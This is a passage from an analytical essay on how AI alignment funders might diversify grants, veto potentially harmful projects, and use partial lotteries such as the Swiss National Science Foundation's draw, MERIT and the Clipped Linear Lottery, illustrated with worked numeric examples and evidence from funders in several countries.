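Whether to spread grants across approaches depends on how much a second success adds to the first. Suppose the only alternative approach is weaker, with a 30% chance of success per project even if its assumption holds. Moving five of the ten grants to it lowers the expected number of successes from 3 to 2.25, but raises the chance of at least one from 50% to about 70%. A fund that needs one method to work should move the grants, while one buying datasets that are each useful on their own should choose the higher expected number of successes.

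To add variety, a funder can group its finalists by the assumption they depend on and discount the score of each project after the first in a group. With a discount of 15% per earlier grant, three control proposals that share an assumption and score 9, 8.5 and 8 count as 9, 7.2 and 5.8. A theory proposal with a score of 7 then comes third instead of last. The choice of groups matters more than the exact discount. Two projects on the same topic can depend on different assumptions, and an interpretability project and a control project may depend on the same access to a company's models.

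The S-process doesn't automatically account for overlap between projects, because recommenders draw a separate curve for each applicant. Raj's curve for one theory project doesn't fall when a similar one gets money, unless he notices the overlap and changes the curve himself. An ARIA director, by contrast, is supposed to consider the programme as a whole from the start.

Funding could also fall across the whole field at once, because many of its donors hold their wealth in AI shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter thought the chance was "not that low" and quoted an estimate of 10% from Claude. After such a loss, a project that needs renewed funding in 2028 might not get it, even if its work is good. A funder can reduce this risk by setting aside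 the full cost of a grant when it makes the award.

### Harmful projects and the veto

Guaranteed picks are most dangerous when a project could do harm. Suppose a proposal would speed up AI capabilities more than safety, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of mistaking it for an excellent idea. If reviewers err independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 41% with five reviewers and 72% with twelve. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*: the more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that one of them will mistake a harmful action for a good one and take it.

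A veto has the opposite problem. Suppose five other reviewers check each guaranteed pick, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of recognising a harmful project and a 10% chance of wrongly seeing harm in a good one.

| Objections needed to block a grant | Harmful projects blocked | Good projects blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 41% |
| 2 | 91% | 8% |
| 3 | 68% | 1% |

If 5% of the picks are harmful, blocking a project after one objection instead of two stops about 80 more good projects for every extra harmful one. Blocking after two objections instead of three stops only about six more good projects for every extra harmful one. Two objections are therefore the best rule if a harmful project does between 6 and 80 times as much damage as a good one does good. For work that could cause a catastrophe, one objection may be enough. Real reviewers don't err independently, so two objections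 from the same school should count for less than two from different schools.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets recommenders object to a grant without stopping it. At least two publicly disendorsed the 2025 recommendation of $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, but the recommendation stayed on the list. A public objection warns other donors and puts pressure on the funder, who can still change the amount. But it doesn't affect money already paid out, and Ovelle Bio had a speculation grant of $305,000 by then.

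The organisers can also intervene. Habryka told Chen that in 2026 the fund blocked all speculation grants to advocacy organisations, affecting about 25 groups and between $3 million and $10 million. Habryka was starting a rival platform, so this account may be incomplete. If it is right, it shows a drawback of vetoing a whole category, because groups that had counted on early money had to wait for the main round even if nobody thought their own projects were harmful.

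At the other extreme, Lightcone Commons gives funders and evaluators no way to block one another's grants. It can refuse to process a grant through its own non-profit or company, but the donor can then pay the recipient directly. This suits a platform for people who disagree deeply, and a veto would be weak anyway because a rich donor can give elsewhere. An alignment fund that spends its own money has no reason to accept the risk of going without vetoes.

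Such a fund could let reviewers object to a project because they think it harmful, but not because they think it useless. Otherwise each school would veto the others' favourites, and only proposals like A in the first example would survive. An objector should describe how the harm would happen, for instance that the method would make training cheaper for every company. The fund could then delay the grant while a specialist with no stake in the project checks the claim, and ask the applicants whether a smaller project or restricted publication would remove the danger.

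## Partial lotteries

A funder often has more good proposals than grants and no reliable way to rank them, even with a good rule for combining scores and a working veto. In a *partial lottery*, reviewers reject the weak proposals and sometimes accept the strongest, and the funder picks at random from the rest. Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, two of the researchers who found that NIH scores barely predict productivity, argued for partial lotteries in *Research Funding* (Fang and Casadevall, 2016). Funders in New Zealand, Germany, Switzerland, Austria and Britain have used lotteries, mostly for small, early-career or high-risk grants.

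### Two draws on the same eight proposals

The most common procedure is a draw among all proposals above a threshold:

1. Reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund.
2. The funder rejects the others.
3. It draws winners from the proposals that passed, all with the same chance, until the money runs out.

The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only near the funding line:

1. A statistical model estimates each proposal's quality from the panel's scores, correcting for harsh and generous members, and puts an interval around each estimate.
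2. The funder ranks the proposals and places a provisional funding line at the last one it can afford.
3. It accepts proposals whose whole interval lies above the line and rejects those whose whole interval lies below.
4. It draws the remaining grants among proposals whose interval contains the line.

Suppose a fund has four grants for eight proposals, scored from 1 to 10, and sets its threshold at 5.

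| Proposal | Score | Interval | Chance in threshold draw | Chance in Swiss draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8.6 | 8.1–9.1 | 57% | 100% |
| B | 7.5 | 7.1–7.9 | 57% | 100% |
| C | 7.2 | 6.6–7.8 | 57% | 50% |
| D | 6.9 | 6.4–7.4 | 57% | 50% |
| E | 6.7 | 6.1–7.3 | 57% | 50% |
| F | 6.5 | 6.0–7.0 | 57% | 50% |
| G | 5.6 | 5.2–6.0 | 57% | 0% |
| H | 4.2 | 3.7–4.7 | 0% | 0% |

In the threshold draw, seven proposals compete for four grants. There is a 29% chance that G wins and A loses, although A is clearly better. In the Swiss draw, the line is at D's score of 6.9. A and B are guaranteed grants, and C, D, E and F compete for the other two.

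The Swiss National Science Foundation uses ranks instead of scores. A proposal's *expected rank* is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better. If three rivals have a 90%, 50% and 20% chance of being better, the expected rank is 2.6. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) tests the method on fellowship proposals from February 2020. The medical panel had money for seven of the 14 proposals it discussed. The method accepted five, rejected five and entered the other four in a draw for the last two fellowships. Three of the five panels needed no draw.

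The draws were small partly because the foundation used 50% intervals, which Heyard and colleagues call a political choice. A 95% interval is about three times as wide. In the example above, it would add B to the draw, giving each of the five proposals a 60% chance.

### What the newer methods change

*MERIT*, short for Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k, comes from *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025). It also starts from intervals, but they don't have to come from a statistical model. A funder could use the range between a proposal's lowest and highest scores.

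1. The funder treats one proposal as better than another only if its whole interval is higher.
2. A program considers every ranking that the intervals allow. It finds the chances that would fund the most of the truly best proposals, on average, if the least favourable of those rankings were true.
3. It adjusts the chances so that no proposal can win while a clearly better one loses.
4. The funder draws the winners using those chances.

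The *Clipped Linear Lottery*, which the same researchers proposed for grants in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026), uses only the scores:

chance = slope × score + shift

A calculated chance below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The funder picks the slope, and a program finds the shift that makes the chances add up to the number of grants. A steeper slope moves the method away from an equal draw among all proposals and towards a strict ranking. With a slope of 0.5, the shift in the example is −2.88, so D's chance is 0.5 × 6.9 − 2.88, or 57%.

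| | Strict ranking | Threshold draw | Swiss draw | MERIT | Clipped Linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 100% | 57% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| C | 100% | 57% | 50% | 60% | 72% |
| D | 100% | 57% | 50% | 60% | 57% |
| E | 0% | 57% | 50% | 60% | 47% |
| F | 0% | 57% | 50% | 20% | 37% |
| Average score of winners | 7.55 | 7.00 | 7.44 | 7.47 | 7.45 |
| True best four funded, in the worst case | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

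MERIT gives F a lower chance than C, D and E because B's interval lies entirely above F's, so F can be among the best four only if B is too. The Swiss rule does not account for this because it compares each proposal only with the line.

The Clipped Linear Lottery is meant to stop small changes in scores from having large effects. Suppose one of D's four reviewers gives it an extra point, which raises its score and interval by 0.25. Under the Swiss rule, the line rises to 7.15, F drops out, B loses its guaranteed grant, and B, C, D and E each have a 75% chance. Under the Clipped Linear Lottery, D gains 10 percentage points and B, C, E and F lose 2.5 each.

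That change doesn't affect the chances under MERIT, but other small changes can make them jump. If F's interval moved up by 0.15, it would overlap B's, and all five proposals from B to F would have a 60% chance, a drop of 40 percentage points for B. Using real review scores from NeurIPS and ICLR, Goldberg and colleagues found that changing one review by one point could move a paper's chance by more than 30 percentage points under either MERIT or the Swiss rule.

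Under both of those rules, adding a grant can also lower an applicant's chances. In the foundation's 2020 data, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52% under the Swiss rule, because the lower line let more proposals into the draw. This can't happen with the Clipped Linear Lottery.

One weakness of the Clipped Linear Lottery is that it could fund F and reject B. It also assumes that a one-point difference means roughly the same thing everywhere on the scale. A funder that trusts its scores enough to assume this will probably find it the easiest of the three interval or score-based methods to explain. MERIT makes more sense when the funder trusts only large differences in scores. Goldberg and colleagues tested both methods on past and simulated reviews, not in live funding rounds.

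### Time, bias and applicants' effort

One argument for drawing lots is that panels spend too long on near-ties. If 12 people discuss 40 borderline proposals for 15 minutes each, they use 120 hours of expert time. A draw could save most of that time, but someone would still have to read the proposals to decide which ones enter the draw.

The University of Leeds found no time saving for reviewers when it added a draw to an internal funding call in 2023. Davies and Ingram, in *Sceptics and champions*, report that four of the seven reviewers who answered a questionnaire had spent as long as usual, and the other three weren't sure. The organisers needed fewer reviewers than the year before (14 instead of 20), but they had also changed other parts of the process.

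Bias is a better reason to use a lottery, and *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”* (Casadevall and Fang, 2016) calls it perhaps the best argument for one. Suppose prejudice takes 0.3 points off D's score. Under a strict ranking, D falls behind E and loses its grant. D's chance of funding falls by 12 percentage points under the Clipped Linear Lottery and doesn't change under the threshold and Swiss draws. But a draw can't protect a proposal that prejudice has pushed below the threshold.

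The most ambitious argument concerns the applicants' time. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat a call for proposals as a contest. Each researcher has an idea and chooses how much work to put into the proposal. The researcher's payoff is

(*v* + *v*₀) × chance of winning − (1 − *k*) × cost of writing

Here *v* is the scientific value of the idea, *v*₀ is the private reward for winning, such as prestige, and *k* is the share of the writing effort that improves the research itself. Good ideas are easier to write up well, so a strong proposal is evidence of a good idea. But when there are fewer grants, applicants have to work harder to stand out, which takes time away from research. If the panel judges perfectly and *v*₀ is zero, the weakest winner loses as much research to writing as the grant produces.

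In a lottery, applicants compete for a ticket, which is worth less than a grant, so they put in less work. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the net gain per grant depends on the share of applicants who enter the draw, not on the share who win. The table applies their example values to a funder that supports 7.5% of applicants, assuming a perfect panel and no private rewards.

| Who enters the draw | Value of the average funded project | Research lost to writing, per grant | Net gain per grant |
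| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 7.5% (no draw needed) | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Top 20% | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Top 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

Opening the draw to the top 45% more than doubles the net gain, even though the average funded project is worth 23% less.

Gross and Bergstrom chose these values for illustration, and the most valuable idea in their example is worth only four times as much as the least valuable. If a few alignment projects are worth a hundred times as much as the typical one, the loss from missing them could easily outweigh all the time saved. Their model also describes long-running calls, where applicants have learned the odds, so a new fund's first lottery might not save much work.

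They cite two cases that suggest effort depends on what applicants stand to win. When Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application, researchers spent more time on it. A two-stage process at the US National Science Foundation also did little to reduce applicants' total workload. The earlier examples may therefore overstate the savings from two-stage calls, because they assumed that people who have less to write spend less time writing.

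### When chance is unnecessary

Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder with a complete probability model never needs a lottery to choose the best set of proposals. A complete model gives the joint probabilities of all possible reviews and true qualities, and the funder must know how much it values each result. A lottery chooses among several possible sets of grants, so its expected value is a weighted average of theirs. At least one of those sets must be worth at least as much as the average, so the funder can pick it without a lottery.

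This is awkward for the Swiss method, which builds such a model and then ignores part of its output. In the example, C scores higher than F in the model, but the method gives them the same chance. The winners' average score is 7.44, compared with 7.55 under a strict ranking.

The proof takes the reviews as given. It doesn't count discussion time, applicants' effort or anything the funder might learn from a draw, so a funder with a perfect model could still want a draw for those reasons.

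Chance can also help when the funder doesn't trust any model. Suppose two proposals have overlapping intervals and there is one grant. Simply picking the first may mean funding the worse one, while a coin toss gives a 50% chance of funding the better one, whichever that is. MERIT extends this to larger pools. In the example, if the true best four were A, B, E and F, a strict ranking would fund only two of them. MERIT funds at least 2.8 of the true best four on average under every ranking the intervals allow.

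Funders have good reasons to distrust models of reviewers' harshness. Goldberg and colleagues point out that these models have often performed poorly in practice, and that funders rarely have data on true quality to check them against. In alignment, a model would also need a probability that control research is worthwhile, and reviewers from different schools of thought would not agree on one.

But planning for the worst case is very cautious. If a funder thinks C is even slightly more likely than E to be the better project, giving them equal chances does worse, on average, than choosing C. Still, the loss seems small. In simulations based on the Swiss model, MERIT selected about as many of the best proposals as ranking by the model's own estimates did.

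The NIH data also suggest that ranking close cases improves outcomes only a little. The fund described earlier has 16 clear winners and 44 more grants to choose from the next 144 proposals. If scores predict outcomes as weakly as they did within NIH's top fifth (a correlation of about 0.09), choosing the 44 best-scoring proposals instead of drawing lots would improve the average outcome by about 0.1 standard deviations. That gain is probably worth having if the scores already exist, but it wouldn't justify much extra reviewing.

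### Results from Britain, Austria and Germany

The British Academy began using a threshold draw for its small research grants in 2022. According to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*, applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round, and about 60% of applicants pass the threshold. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, estimate that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year. To rule out a general trend, they also used data from two of the Academy's fellowship schemes.

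The share of applications from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. The gap between the two shares stayed at two percentage points, so the lottery seems to have had more effect on who applied than on how applicants fared.

Extra applicants are welcome if they include good researchers who had been put off applying, but somebody has to read their proposals. If an alignment call with 800 applications grew by 70%, the overall rise that the Academy reports, it would receive 560 more. At half an hour each, initial screening would take another 280 hours.

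The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme gives €50,000 to €175,000 to high-risk projects of up to two years. The fund removes applicants' names, and its scientific board screens the proposals. An international jury then decides which of the remaining proposals are fundable, and the winners are drawn at random from those. *Funding high-risk research* (Vingre) describes an evaluation by the consultancy Technopolis that compared the programme with the fund's ordinary grants. Awards in 1000 Ideas depended less on applicants' past citations and more on signs of novel or interdisciplinary work. The funded projects' citations also varied more. About a quarter of the winners said their project had failed to meet its original aims, though most had no trouble publishing.

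A funder of unusual ideas would hope for this result, but the draw may not have caused it. Every proposal in the draw has the same chance, so the draw can't favour novel work. The call for risky ideas, the hidden names and the jury's instructions could all have favoured it. The draw does stop a panel from using applicants' reputations to choose among the finalists.

A German foundation for university teaching held its lottery before anyone had judged the ideas. In 2024 it received 6,033 expressions of interest of up to 1,500 characters each. It checked them for eligibility, drew 500, received 461 full proposals and funded 152 after review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of working hours to estimate the cost of the whole process, including applicants' time, at €4.19 million. That is 68% less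 than the estimated €13.13 million for a call in which everyone interested went straight to a full proposal.

Most of that saving comes from asking for fewer full proposals, which a funder can do without a lottery. Two people could have spent ten minutes each on every one of the 5,792 eligible short forms for about €77,000, at the study's rate of €40 an hour, adding less than 2% to the total cost. The foundation could then have invited full proposals for the 500 best ideas instead of a random 500. Gross and Bergstrom would reply that applicants work harder on a short form when somebody is going to judge it. If each applicant had spent five more hours, the cost would have risen by another €1.2 million, but the process would still have cost less than half as much as the conventional call.

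An alignment fund would lose a lot by holding a lottery before review. If it drew 101 of 800 applications without reading them, only one of the eight best would get through on average, compared with about three if it read them with a validity of 0.3. If the final panel also had a validity of 0.3, choosing 60 grants from the 101 drawn would give a selection gain of about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.57 for choosing them from the whole pool. A lottery before review makes sense only if a fund can't read its applications or has good reason to think it would learn nothing from reading them.

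### What applicants object to

When applicants to the German call were asked to choose between two systems with the same overall odds, 49.6% preferred the lottery and 47.8% preferred ordinary review. About 84% favoured the lottery on the amount of work involved, but only 35% thought it fairer and about a quarter expected it to fund better projects. Only 15.6% of applicants started the survey, so the split among all applicants could be different.

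The Leeds study has answers from only 12 applicants, but it records their objections in detail. Three said the draw had made them less keen to apply. Four were not at all convinced by the reasons for it, including two who had won funding. One wrote that funders should justify their decisions, "not leave them to chance". Another worried that a draw can't steer money towards important areas. A reviewer thought early-career researchers might lose out, because a panel sometimes gives them the benefit of the doubt. Another reviewer was unhappy to see favourite proposals lose to weaker ones.

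Some of the complaints were about poor communication. One applicant asked which model had made the random choice and how biased its training might be, when a short script had shuffled the numbers one to six. Another couldn't tell from the rejection email whether the proposal had failed the review or lost the draw. Losing a draw is also frustrating because there is nothing to fix before the next round. A funder can tell applicants who lose a draw that their proposals were good enough, and enter them in the next draw without a new review.

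The draw must also be visibly honest. The Swiss foundation draws papers from a glass jar in public. Leeds planned to repeat its draw if the result favoured a privileged group. This was well meant but risky, because applicants may suspect a funder that redraws after seeing who won. The funder could instead hold separate draws from the start, for example one for each research area. An alignment fund should also finish its checks for possible harm before the draw, because cancelling a winner afterwards would look like rigging.

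### A draw as an experiment

Ordinary grant data can't show what funding achieves, because the panel chose the winners for being better. In a lottery, winners and losers differ only by chance, so a large enough gap in their later results can be attributed to the grant.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among shortlisted applicants since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of these researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and had 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43).

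The result is consistent with both a 33% drop in publications and a 39% rise, so it doesn't show that the grants did nothing. Some losers may also have found money elsewhere, and total publications are a crude measure of what one grant produced. Before there were any results, Casadevall and Fang strongly suspected that going without money would hurt researchers' output, but the trial is too small to show whether they were right.

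A rough formula gives the smallest difference, in standard deviations, that a comparison has a four-in-five chance of detecting:

smallest difference = 2.8 × √(1 ÷ winners + 1 ÷ losers)

| Winners | Losers | Smallest difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 44 | 44 | 0.60 |
| 44 | 100 | 0.51 |
| 60 | 60 | 0.51 |
| 60 | 740 | 0.38 |
| 392 | 392 | 0.20 |

The first row is the New Zealand trial, assuming the researchers split evenly. The second is the alignment fund that accepts 16 clear winners and draws 44 more from 144. If its grants improved outcomes by 0.2 standard deviations, the fund would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. Tracking more losers would help, but with 60 winners the smallest detectable difference can never fall below 2.8 ÷ √60, or 0.36.

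A fund of this size can still detect large effects. With 44 winners and 100 losers, it would probably detect the effect if a grant raised the share of projects that produce a working tool from 30% to 60%. It should choose such outcomes in advance and ask everyone in the draw to agree to a follow-up before they know who has won.

Testing whether a lottery chooses worse projects than a panel is much harder, because both groups get money. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues worked through a trial at a large British health programme in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (2023). The trial would need 132 funded projects chosen by lottery and 132 chosen by a panel to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. If one application in five succeeds, that means 1,320 applications. Four panels would take 7.3 years to make enough awards, and the final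 outcomes would arrive in about year 17.

Even that trial would probably be too small. The NIH figures suggest that ranking close cases improves outcomes by about 0.1 standard deviations, not 0.4. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that small, a trial would need nearly 1,600 funded projects in each group, or more than 50 years of grants for a fund that makes 60 a year. Several funders could pool their results, but they would first have to agree on a common outcome measure.

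A funder can answer some questions without holding a real draw. Stafford and colleagues suggest "shadow experiments", in which the panel decides as usual and the funder simulates a lottery on the same shortlist. An alignment fund could run ten thousand simulated draws in seconds and see whether its panel gave more grants to interpretability, or to a few well-known universities, than chance would have.
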